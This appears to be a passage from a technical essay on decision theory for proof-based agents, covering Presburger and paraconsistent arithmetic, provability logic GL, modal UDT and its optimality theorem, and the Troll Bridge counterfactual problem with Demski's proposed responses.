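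The procedure works because the language can express so little. Any set of numbers that a Presburger formula defines eventually repeats with a fixed period. The square numbers do not, so no formula defines them, and therefore none defines multiplication, which would be enough to define the squares. Encoding a program's run as two numbers requires multiplication, so "A() = 1" has no general translation into Presburger arithmetic.

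A designer can avoid this problem by using a variable a for the action. Newcomb's problem then becomes "if a = 1 then u = 1,000,000, and if a = 2 then u = 1,000", and Presburger arithmetic gives the payoff for each value of a. Neither supposition is impossible, because a can take either value. But the designer has already assumed that the prediction varies with a, which the proofs in PA were supposed to establish.

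Deciding Presburger sentences is also slow. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision algorithm needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences of n symbols. Their result does not depend on any unproved hypothesis. If c were one tenth, some sentences of 100 symbols would take at least 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308.

The strange alternatives are inconsistent theories of arithmetic. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In the philosopher Graham Priest's logic LP, a sentence can be true, false or both. *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics* (Tedder 2021) describes finite models of arithmetic in LP that arise from merging numbers. Suppose we keep the numbers from 0 to 7,999 separate and merge all the others into one element, which is its own successor.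 The equation 8,000 = 8,001 is then both true, because the two numbers have become one element, and false, because they were different before the merger. Sums below 8,000 are unaffected, so 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is only true and 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is only false.

Merging numbers can make a sentence both true and false, but the sentence keeps any truth value it already had, so every sentence of true arithmetic remains true in the merged model. A program can decide whether a given sentence is true there by checking all 8,001 elements, although a sentence with three nested quantifiers requires about 5 × 10^11 checks. The model's theory is therefore decidable and contains all of true arithmetic, yet it still leaves out some sentences, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7337.

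This still gives the wrong conditionals to an agent that needs to reason about a false statement. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. "The agent does not take both boxes" is true and remains true after the merger. In LP, a material conditional is true whenever the negation of its antecedent is true, so "If the agent takes both boxes, it gets u" is true for every u, as it was in PA.

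Tedder also considers the logic A3, which adds a stronger conditional. This conditional is true if its antecedent is only false, and otherwise has the same truth value as its consequent. So "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000,000" is true whether its antecedent is only false or both true and false, because the agent does get $1,000,000. In every model of this kind, A3 therefore gives the payoff from one-boxing as a payoff from two-boxing.

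Decidability also depends on how one writes the axioms. Tedder shows that Q with the A3 conditional holds in every finite model that arranges the numbers in a cycle, so this version of Q has decidable extensions that do not contain every sentence. Raphael Robinson's other theory, R, is weaker than Q in classical logic, but with the A3 conditional it rules out these models because it includes the axiom that any number less than or equal to n is one of 0, 1, ..., n. In a cycle, one can get from any number to any other by adding, so every number is less than or equal to 0, and the axiom fails.

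## Replacing arithmetic by a decidable logic of provability

In Newcomb's problem, an oracle agent's questions about what PA proves involve almost no arithmetic. The sentences about the agent and its payoff use only "not", "and", "if" and "PA proves that". A logic with just these expressions can be decidable even though PA isn't.

### The language and axioms of GL

Provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, has letters p, q and so on that stand for any sentences, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the usual connectives, and the box. It has no numbers and no "for all". As before, □A means that PA proves A, so ¬□⊥ is Con(PA). The axioms are the tautologies of propositional logic and every formula of these two forms:

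□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

The second axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem, which PA can prove. The two rules let us infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. The formula □A → □□A follows from the axioms and rules, but □A → A does not, because PA proves □A → A only when it proves A.

To translate a formula of GL into arithmetic, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and each box with the formula that expresses provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves all its translations. It is fairly easy to show that PA proves the translations of GL's theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains how Solovay proved the other direction. Given a formula that GL does not prove, he started from a finite tree of possible worlds in which the formula fails, and imitated the tree inside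 arithmetic to find a translation that PA does not prove. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a proof of Solovay's theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified.

Solovay's theorem also holds for ZFC and many other theories, provided they prove no false Σ1 sentence, so PA and ZFC have the same provability logic, GL. Results about agents in GL therefore carry over from one theory to another, but GL gives no basis for choosing one of them as the reference theory. The only choice that can be expressed in GL is how many consistency statements to add.

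### Agents and problems that refer to each other

In GL, an explicit formula can replace a sentence built with the diagonal lemma. If every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a box, an algorithm finds a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved this fixed-point theorem in 1975. Any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, if A(p) is ¬□p, then B is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence G is therefore equivalent in PA to Con(PA), which doesn't refer to itself.

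The theorem fails without the restriction to boxes, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and p ↔ p has two. An agent that acts on proofs always satisfies the restriction, because the payoff appears only inside boxes in its rule. When we substitute the definition of the payoff, the action therefore appears only inside boxes too, wherever it appears in that definition. *A primer on provability logic* gives a version of the theorem for several formulas at once, which covers agents with many actions and games between agents.

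Uniqueness also helps an agent find its copies. If two programs provably satisfy the same equation, PA proves that they act alike, even if they are written in different languages. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this to study programs that read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates with any other version of FairBot. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own text can't be described in this way, because it treats two equivalent opponents differently.

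### Modal UDT

Slepnev's agent for Newcomb's problem is an example of *modal UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory written in GL. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. If every search fails, it takes a default action.

To use PA+1 instead, we replace "PA proves A" with "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then A", or □(¬□⊥ → A). For PA+n, we replace ¬□⊥ with ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. The agent still needs an oracle if we describe it in arithmetic, but we can calculate what it does in GL.

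### Calculating with worlds

The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The contradiction ⊥ is false at all of them, and "not", "and" and "if" work as usual within each world. The sentence □A is true at world n if A is true at every world with a smaller number. No world comes before world 0, so every boxed sentence is true there, including □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent at world 0. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and in general ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true from world n onwards.

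The real natural numbers do not correspond to any of these worlds, because every PA+n is consistent. But if a sentence without letters has the same truth value at every world from some point onwards, that is its actual truth value. If the sentence is true at every world from n onwards, then ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies it at every world. GL proves any sentence without letters that is true at every world, so PA proves this implication, and PA+n proves the sentence. Since PA+n is sound, the sentence is true. If the sentence is instead false from some world onwards, the same argument shows that its negation is true.

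Every sentence's truth value eventually stops changing. A boxed sentence can change only from true to false, because once A has failed at one world, □A is false at all later ones. If two successive worlds agree on every boxed sentence, nothing changes after that, so a calculation with k boxed sentences settles by world k. *Provability Models* (2025) uses the same levels for formulas with letters to show that GL proves a formula exactly when, for every k, it proves that □ᵏ⊥ implies the formula.

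When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at world 0 because every boxed sentence is true there. They both cooperate at world 1 because they did at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later world.

Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would cooperate even with DefectBot at world 0, because every boxed sentence is true there. PA would therefore not prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and two copies of PrudentBot would defect against each other from world 1 onwards. PA+1 excludes world 0, and PrudentBot defects against DefectBot at every later world. With the second proof in PA+1, the two copies cooperate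 at every world.

A computer can do these calculations quickly, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program. Formulas that contain letters are harder, because they require a search through branching trees of worlds, not just a single chain. A program can always decide whether GL proves such a formula, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make the search more efficient, and it starts from a tree-hypersequent proof system.

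### A bet on the consistency of PA

Suppose action 1 wins if PA is consistent, and action 2 wins if it is not. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 1. Modal UDT with PA searches in order for proofs that action 1 implies winning, that action 2 implies winning, that action 1 implies losing, and that action 2 implies losing. A search succeeds at a world if its implication is true at every earlier world.

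| World | PA is consistent | First search to succeed | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Action 1 wins | 1 | Loses |
| 1 | Yes | Action 2 wins | 2 | Loses |
| 2 | Yes | Action 1 loses | 1 | Wins |
| 3 | Yes | Action 2 loses | 2 | Loses |
| 4 and later | Yes | Action 2 loses | 2 | Loses |

At world 1, for instance, the first search fails because the agent took action 1 at world 0 and lost. The second succeeds because the agent did not take action 2 at world 0, so "if the agent takes action 2, it wins" is true there. Worlds 3 and 4 agree on every boxed sentence, so the agent really takes action 2 and loses.

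PA proves "if the agent takes action 2, it loses", because this is true at every world in the table. If PA is inconsistent, the first search succeeds and the agent takes action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and action 2 loses. The agent takes action 2 because this is the only one of the four implications that PA proves, and it never uses its default action. Fallenstein concluded that the agent would take its default action, on the grounds that PA doesn't settle its own consistency and so proves nothing about either action.

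The order of the actions also matters. If the agent checks action 2 before action 1 for each outcome, it takes actions 2, 2, 1, 1 at the first four worlds and action 1 from then on, so it wins. PA then proves that action 1 wins, because the agent would have taken action 2 if PA were inconsistent. The agent wins by luck, since the proof depends on what it does in an inconsistent world and not on whether PA is consistent.

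With PA+1, the agent ignores world 0. At worlds 0 and 1 it has no earlier worlds to check, so its first search succeeds and it takes action 1. Because it wins at world 1, its first search also succeeds at world 2, and so on, so it takes action 1 at every world and wins. It also wins if it checks action 2 first, although it then takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1. But the PA+1 agent loses a bet on the consistency of PA+1 in the same way as the PA agent loses the original bet.

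### The optimality theorem

For a large class of problems, adding enough consistency statements always works. Call a problem *extensional* if it is fair in the sense that any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. If P(a) is the sentence that describes winning when a describes the agent's action, the problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

With more than two actions or outcomes, each has its own sentence, and the same condition applies to all of them together. GL proves the condition whenever the agent's action appears only outside boxes in the problem. The bet is an example, since its only boxed sentence is about PA. Newcomb's problem is another if the predictor runs the agent's program, because her prediction then equals the agent's action.

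Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found the first version of the theorem, for agents with limited proof lengths. In GL, it states that for every provably extensional problem there is a number n such that modal UDT with PA+n gets the best outcome that any agent can get. The proof has three steps:

1. Each action has some true outcome. For each action, the sentence that it leads to that outcome contains no letters, so it is true from some world onwards. Let n be a world from which all these sentences are true. PA+n then proves the true outcome of every action.
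2. Suppose the agent found a proof in PA+n that some action leads to an outcome better than any agent can get. It would take that action, and since PA+n is sound, it would get that outcome, which is impossible. So all the searches for better outcomes fail.
3. When the agent reaches the best outcome that is really available, at least one search succeeds. The agent takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and by soundness it gets that outcome.

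Any number larger than n also works. To find a suitable n, a designer can fix each action in turn, count the boxed sentences in the problem, including those in the description of any other agent it refers to, and take the largest count. The designer doesn't need to know which action is best. The bet has one boxed sentence, □⊥, and needs only PA+1.

The later version of the theorem is more useful than an early one because it needs only statements of consistency, whatever the problem. The early version added to PA an axiom stating the true outcome of every action, and one could object that this makes the theorem nearly trivial, since an agent that knows these outcomes will choose well. Paul Christiano suggested, and Fallenstein proved, that less information can also be enough. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if modal UDT's theory proves what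 the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

Another limitation, which *Third-person counterfactuals* points out, is that the theorem shows the agent to be "best" only in comparison with other agents that one could put in its place. This is a physical counterfactual rather than a logical one about the agent's own program. According to the post, its author and colleagues chose the physical version because it seemed easier to reason about, although they seem to really care about the logical one.

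### Evil problems

The number n has to depend on the problem, because for any given agent there is a provably extensional problem on which it does worse than a very simple rival. The blogger drnickbone devised these "evil" problems. Each one is built around a particular agent, the victim, and pays $5 for taking the action the victim takes on that same problem and $10 for taking any other. The victim gets $5, whereas a program that always takes another action gets $10. The problem is extensional because the victim's choice is a fixed fact, so the payment depends only on the action taken.

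If the victim is modal UDT with PA and there are two actions, it gets $5 at every world, whatever it does. At world 0 it takes action 1. At world 1 it takes action 2, because "action 2 pays $10" is true at world 0, where it didn't take action 2. At world 2 neither action provably pays $10, so it looks for a proof that one pays $5. It finds one for action 1, and takes that action at world 2 and at every later world.

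Modal UDT with PA+1 gets $10 on the problem aimed at the PA agent, because it takes action 1 at worlds 0, 1 and 2, and action 2 from world 3 onwards. The PA+1 agent has its own evil problem, which a stronger agent can solve, and so on without end. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which lets the designer choose the theory after seeing the problem.

This does not count much against modal UDT, because every agent fails some problem of this kind, just as every agent fails some unfair problem. The rival also has an unfair advantage if it has to outthink the victim to find out what the victim will do. Modal UDT would choose just as well if someone told it the answer. Randomising does not help much, because a variant with three or more actions pays the larger sum for the action that the victim is least likely to take. If the victim's own program had returned the other action, the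 victim would still have got $5, because the prediction would have changed to match.

### Predictors who search for proofs

The theorem doesn't cover problems in which the agent's action appears inside a provability operator, as it does when a predictor relies on proofs. Two agents may take the same action even though PA can prove it for only one of them. For example, PA proves one-boxing for a program that always one-boxes, but not for an agent that one-boxes only when PA is consistent.

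Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem puts the million in the box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. An agent that always takes one box gets the million. Modal UDT with PA, if it checks one-boxing first, takes one box at world 0, both at worlds 1 and 2, and one at world 3. From world 4 onwards all its searches fail, so it takes its default action. PA therefore doesn't prove that it takes one box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes, and nothing if its default is to take one.

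No agent that chooses only by what PA proves can do well on all such problems. In one problem, the agent might win if PA proves that it takes action 1, and in another, if PA proves that it takes action 2. At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the agent takes the same action there in both problems. But to win both, it would have to take action 1 at every world in the first problem and action 2 at every world in the second.

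A much stronger predictor doesn't necessarily help either. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that uses PA for its first search, PA+1 for its second and so on, so that later searches can use the consistency of the earlier theories. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent takes action 1 at worlds 0 to 101 and action 2 from world 102 onwards, so in fact it takes action 2. But because it takes action 1 at worlds 100 and 101, PA+100 can't prove that it takes action 2, though PA+102 can. PA+100 fails even though the agent makes only a few searches, all in much weaker theories.

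### What GL leaves out

GL cannot express most of arithmetic. A letter can stand for Goodstein's theorem, but GL has no axioms that distinguish it from any other sentence. Every sentence of GL without letters is settled by some PA+n, whereas no PA+n proves Goodstein's theorem. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to a bet on Goodstein's theorem, even though the bet's outcome depends only on the agent's action. Barasz and colleagues note that there are also agents whose behaviour no PA+n settles.

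Adding more of arithmetic to GL soon makes it undecidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens if we add quantifiers over sentences. If we instead add quantifiers over numbers, no algorithm can even list the formulas whose translations are all provable in PA. An agent that cooperates only with opponents that no program can exploit needs a quantifier of this kind, because "no program" is a claim about all programs.

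GL also ignores the length of proofs, so □A is true however long the shortest proof of A is. The designer of an agent with a limit on proof length needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and has to check that the limit is high enough for each step. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* derives this version from a weaker assumption than before. The length of the proof needed to check a given proof inside the theory only has to be polynomial in the length of the given proof, rather than proportional to it. Results in GL are therefore a good guide to what agents with high enough limits will do, but we can't use them to work out how high the limits must be.

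Finally, GL has no probabilities. It can still handle an ordinary coin toss if we describe each result separately. Slepnev does this for a driver who has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and turn off at the second, but can't remember which one he has reached. The driver sees a coin toss at each intersection. For each of the four possible pairs of tosses, Slepnev uses a sentence that is true if and only if the driver gets home. The agent first looks for a strategy that provably gets him home in all four cases, then in three, and so on. The best strategies succeed in only one case, for example continuing on heads and turning off on tails. The same method fails for a logical coin such as a distant digit of pi, because PA refutes all but one of its values.

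## Testing what the theory says about the action not taken

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents that could replace it. To judge whether modal UDT itself would have done better by acting differently, we have to work out what its reference theory implies about an action it never takes, and then ask whether that implication is right.

### Models of PA as impossible worlds

PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. So an oracle agent that looks for a proof of A()=a → U()=u is in effect checking whether U() returns u in every model where it takes action a. Fallenstein describes these models as the agent's impossible worlds. Unlike the philosophers' lists of sentences, they satisfy all of PA's axioms, and nobody has to rank them by similarity, because every model in which the agent takes the action counts.

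Fallenstein noticed how the chicken rule ensures that each action occurs in at least one model. Suppose an oracle agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and consider a model in which it takes both. Any proof that really exists also exists in every model, so in this one the agent still finds that one box yields $1,000,000 and two boxes yield $1,000. As before, finding a second payoff for either action would trigger the chicken rule, and otherwise the agent would take one box. It therefore takes both boxes only because of the chicken rule, so the sentence "PA refutes two-boxing" is true in the model.

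No ordinary number encodes such a refutation, but the model has a nonstandard number that meets the definition of one. The same thing happens to modal UDT, even though it has no explicit chicken rule. If it checks one-boxing first, it takes both boxes only at world 1, where "PA refutes two-boxing" is true because the agent takes one box at world 0.

These are odd places to look for the consequences of an action. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where the money depends only on what the agent does, but it can when the money depends on what PA proves.

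### Exactly one outcome for each action

*Third-person counterfactuals* separates the counterfactuals an agent uses while deciding, which Fallenstein calls first-person, from those someone else uses to judge whether the agent should have acted differently. Let Aᵢ stand for "the agent takes action i" and Uⱼ for "outcome j results". Fallenstein's third-person test is that action i leads to outcome j if

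PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and PA does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

The test can fail to give an answer in two ways. If PA refutes the action, no model contains it, and we have too few counterfactuals. This happens with the program that always chooses Low, so the test gives no answer about High or Med. The procedure that searched for the best provable outcome recommended Med in that case. If PA does not refute the action but different outcomes follow it in different models, the counterfactuals are ambiguous. For example, in the bet on the consistency of PA, when modal UDT with PA checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at world 0 and loses, and takes it at world 2 and wins.

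Fallenstein calls an agent and its problem fully informative when every action leads to exactly one outcome. Modal UDT then always takes an action that is best according to the test. If there were a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, that action would have two outcomes, and PA would prove that the agent doesn't take it, which full informativeness rules out. The search therefore continues until it reaches the best outcome on the test's list.

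Full informativeness is too strict a requirement if taken literally. Suppose modal UDT chooses between a $10 bill and a $5 bill and checks the $10 bill first. It takes the $10 at every world, so PA proves that it doesn't take the $5, and an obviously good choice fails the test because there are too few counterfactuals. Fallenstein therefore also accepts cases in which PA proves that some action gives the best possible outcome, since modal UDT will then get that outcome.

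A commenter proposed letting the test use true extra axioms, and Fallenstein agreed that consistency statements would be enough. Adding Con(PA) repairs the test for the bet by excluding world 0. Action 1 then wins wherever the agent takes it, and action 2 loses. The agent actually takes action 2, so the test now correctly classifies its choice as bad. Fallenstein suggested building the same idea into the agent, which would try PA first and move to PA+1 and beyond whenever the counterfactuals were ambiguous.

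The test also gives a sensible result for the evil problem aimed at the PA agent. The agent takes each action at some world, so the result is that both actions lead to $5.

### A wrong answer that passes

Fallenstein then found a problem where the test gives a definite answer that seems to be wrong. Action 2 always gives the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. In symbols:

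- Best: A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁
- Middle: A₂
- Worst: A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

PA is sound, so an agent that takes action 1 is not one that PA proves won't take it. Any agent that really takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, and a program that always takes it does so without any reasoning. Modal UDT with PA takes action 2. Its behaviour at the worlds of provability logic is as follows, if it checks action 1 first:

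| World | PA refutes action 1 | First search to succeed | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Action 1 gives the best | 1 | Worst |
| 1 | No | Action 2 gives the best | 2 | Middle |
| 2 and later | No | Action 2 gives the middle | 2 | Middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take action 1. So the worst outcome follows action 1 at every world where the agent takes it, and PA proves that action 1 gives the worst outcome.

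Löb's theorem gives the same result without the table. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that the agent does not take action 1". Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent takes action 1.

1. Since PA proves X, it proves that action 1 gives the worst outcome.
2. PA also proves that action 2 gives the middle outcome, so the search never goes further than that. The agent can have taken action 1 only because it found a proof that action 1 gives the best outcome or the middle one.
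3. PA therefore proves two different outcomes for action 1, and so refutes action 1.

This shows that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. If the agent really took action 1, PA would then refute a true statement, so the agent takes action 2.

Neither visible failure occurs. PA refutes neither action and proves exactly one outcome for each. The case is fully informative, and the agent's choice passes the test. Changing the search order does not change the verdict, because an agent that checks action 2 first takes action 1 only at world 1, where PA again refutes it.

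The test's answer conflicts with our intuition, and there is good evidence that the test's answer is wrong. In Betting on Logic, holding PA's theorems fixed and holding PA's reliability fixed gave different answers. Here they give the same answer, and the test's answer differs from it. PA does not in fact refute action 1, so if its theorems stay the same, action 1 gives the best outcome. If PA stays reliable instead, it does not refute action 1 in a case where the agent takes it, so action 1 again gives the best outcome.

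Stronger axioms help in part. If we run the test in PA+1 while the agent still uses PA, world 0 drops out and PA+1 refutes action 1. The test then has too few counterfactuals, so we can see the failure, but we still don't learn what action 1 would have led to. If the agent itself uses PA+1, it takes action 1 at every world and gets the best outcome. But we can write a matching problem for that agent, which depends on whether PA+1 refutes action 1, and there it takes action 2. The optimality theorem gives no guarantee in either case, because both problems depend on what a theory proves about the agent.

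### Troll Bridge

A problem that doesn't mention what PA proves about the agent produces the same kind of counterfactual. Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and taking a worse path through the stream 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

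The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst, as modal UDT does, and for each one it checks crossing first. Let X now be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.

1. PA proves that not crossing yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0.
2. Either proof conflicts with X, so PA refutes crossing.
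3. A refuted action implies every payoff, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The agent looks for this proof before any other, and PA can verify that the search succeeds. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So X is true if PA proves X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent concludes that it would be blown up if it crossed, so it goes through the stream. PA is consistent, so the bridge would have been safe.

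The essay's version of this proof applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the comments that this is not valid in general. If it were, PA would prove (□B → B) → B for every B, and taking B to be 0 = 1, PA would prove its own inconsistency. The steps above avoid this error by proving □X → X for the whole conditional X, with no assumption left open, before applying Löb's theorem.

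Armstrong also objected, correctly, that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. If the agent checks not crossing first, it stays off the bridge at world 0 and crosses at every later world, so PA proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses safely. Demski replies that it is worrying enough if whether an agent acts sensibly depends on such details. He adds that the troll can change its rule to suit the agent, since it aims to punish whatever counts as a dumb reason for that agent. One such rule is to blow up the bridge exactly when PA refutes crossing. With outcomes of 10, 0 and −10, this is Fallenstein's problem, where both search orders give the wrong answer.

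Fallenstein's problem is therefore harder to escape by rewriting the agent, but the simplest form of Troll Bridge is a fairer test. The only boxed sentence in Troll Bridge is the statement that PA is inconsistent, so agents that act alike get the same payoff and the optimality theorem applies. Modal UDT with PA+1 crosses and gets 10. But the troll is supposed to test whichever theory the agent uses, so moving from PA to PA+1 only changes which consistency statement the troll checks.

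### Whether the agent reasons badly

Some readers thought the agent was right not to cross. One put its case roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent; only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I shouldn't cross. Demski grants that a proof-based agent can't be expected to cross, because it can't prove that its logic is consistent and has no way to weigh a small risk. Demski's objection is to the counterfactual, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed but is instead certain of disaster, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

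Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the next few moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after a move that looks bad. It is still objectionable if the player's only reason for thinking the move bad is that they would play badly after it.

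Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditional is right for an observer. Anyone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. This seems correct, and it explains why the conditional is provable but useless for deciding, because the agent needs to know what crossing would lead to, not what an observer should infer from seeing it cross.

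The bridge problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with an inconsistent logic in place of the lesion. EDT abstains from smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, and the proof-based agent stays off the bridge because crossing would be bad news about its logic. An advocate of FDT who favors smoking in the lesion problem can hardly accept the proof-based agent's refusal to cross.

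In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent can weigh risks, so an inability to do so can't explain why it stays. This agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays if it assigns probability zero to staying, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. Its expected utility for crossing was then below zero, so it can only have crossed because it assigned probability zero to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays.

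The size of the loss doesn't matter here. Even if being blown up meant losing only a millionth of a unit, the agent would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid it, which is hard to defend as caution.

An agent with limited computing power can expect to gain by crossing until it finds the proof. But the proof is short, and an agent that accepts proofs will change its mind when it finds this one. For agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The proof checker Lean has verified results of that kind for the game-playing programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, so a length limit by itself is unlikely to protect the agent if the limit is high enough. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time,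 then find the argument and stop.

A commenter proposed that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches dangerous proofs, or return to an earlier state of belief if it reaches one. Demski replied that an agent's early thoughts are its least reliable, so an agent that stopped early enough to avoid the proofs would do poorly on other problems. If it returned to an earlier state, it would also need to remember enough to avoid the same path, and that memory might reveal the danger.

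The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs, but it also lets the agent take an action for a bad reason. This is a problem for the designer in Troll Bridge, where the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

### Letting counterfactual beliefs differ from proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes to stop deriving counterfactuals from provable conditionals. A theory of counterfactuals might instead allow many different beliefs about what would happen and impose only a few coherence conditions. The model is probability theory, which allows you to assign any probability to rain as long as your probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.

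The most permissive version mainly requires that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true. The agent always takes the action it expects to turn out best, and it has no chicken rule. This blocks the Troll Bridge argument. Even if the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it may still believe that it would get 10 if it crossed, and so it may cross for a good reason. The troll then has no cause to blow up the bridge, so the argument can't derive X from "PA proves X".

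Demski rejects this version as too free, partly because of an argument that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can sell it bets that together are sure to lose money.

The other reason concerns learning. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one, and considers itself equally likely to take one box or both. Under the causal hypothesis, it expects $5 from taking one box and $6 from taking both. Under the rival hypothesis, that the prediction matches the choice, it expects $10 from taking one and $1 from taking both. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the rival hypothesis predicted. But if it believes the causal hypothesis, it concludes that the large box was full and that taking both would have yielded $11. No observation tests this belief,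 so the agent can keep it however often it plays.

Demski's preferred version adds enough constraints that counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in reality, but still lets them differ inside a hypothetical. Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. In the Troll Bridge argument, we suppose that the agent has proved that crossing is disastrous. Its conditional expectation then drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at 10, so it may still cross and get 10. The argument therefore fails, and the agent never proves that crossing is disastrous. In reality the two expectations remain equal, so nobody can exploit a difference between them.

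The troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross either, no agent could do well and there would be nothing to explain.

A commenter found the freedom alarming, because an agent that keeps expecting 10 after its own logic has proved −10 is ignoring what looks like conclusive evidence, and its judgement might be unreliable elsewhere too. Demski accepts that the agent must do this in order to cross. The proof never turns up in practice, and an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has a different kind of evidence about crossing. The five-and-ten problem had already shown that what an action provably implies can be a bad guide to what would happen if the agent took it.

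That is a fair reply for an agent with experience of bridges. It is much weaker for an agent that faces a choice only once, because the coherence conditions barely constrain its untested beliefs. It also makes the reference theory less important, since the choice between PA and PA+1 would no longer determine what an untaken action would have led to. The preferred version also doesn't exist yet. Demski considers adding axioms, or using bets that return the stake if their condition is false and whose prices don't respond to proofs of the conditional, but writes, "I have not yet concretely constructed any way out."

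Later work has mostly avoided the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem fails, so the Troll Bridge argument would fail too. But the theorem holds for PA, so an agent that used such a logic could not treat "I know that" as meaning "PA proves that". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proofs with probabilities because they want agents that keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem makes this difficult for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. The probabilistic Troll Bridge shows that probabilities alone don't stop an agent from reasoning in a circle about its own acts.

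The essay *operationalizing fdt* returns to graph surgery and tries to define a logical counterpart of Pearl's intervention. An agent that used this intervention would cross the bridge if the graph had no arrow from its action to the consistency of PA. Few people would draw that arrow, but the approach still requires someone to supply the graph.

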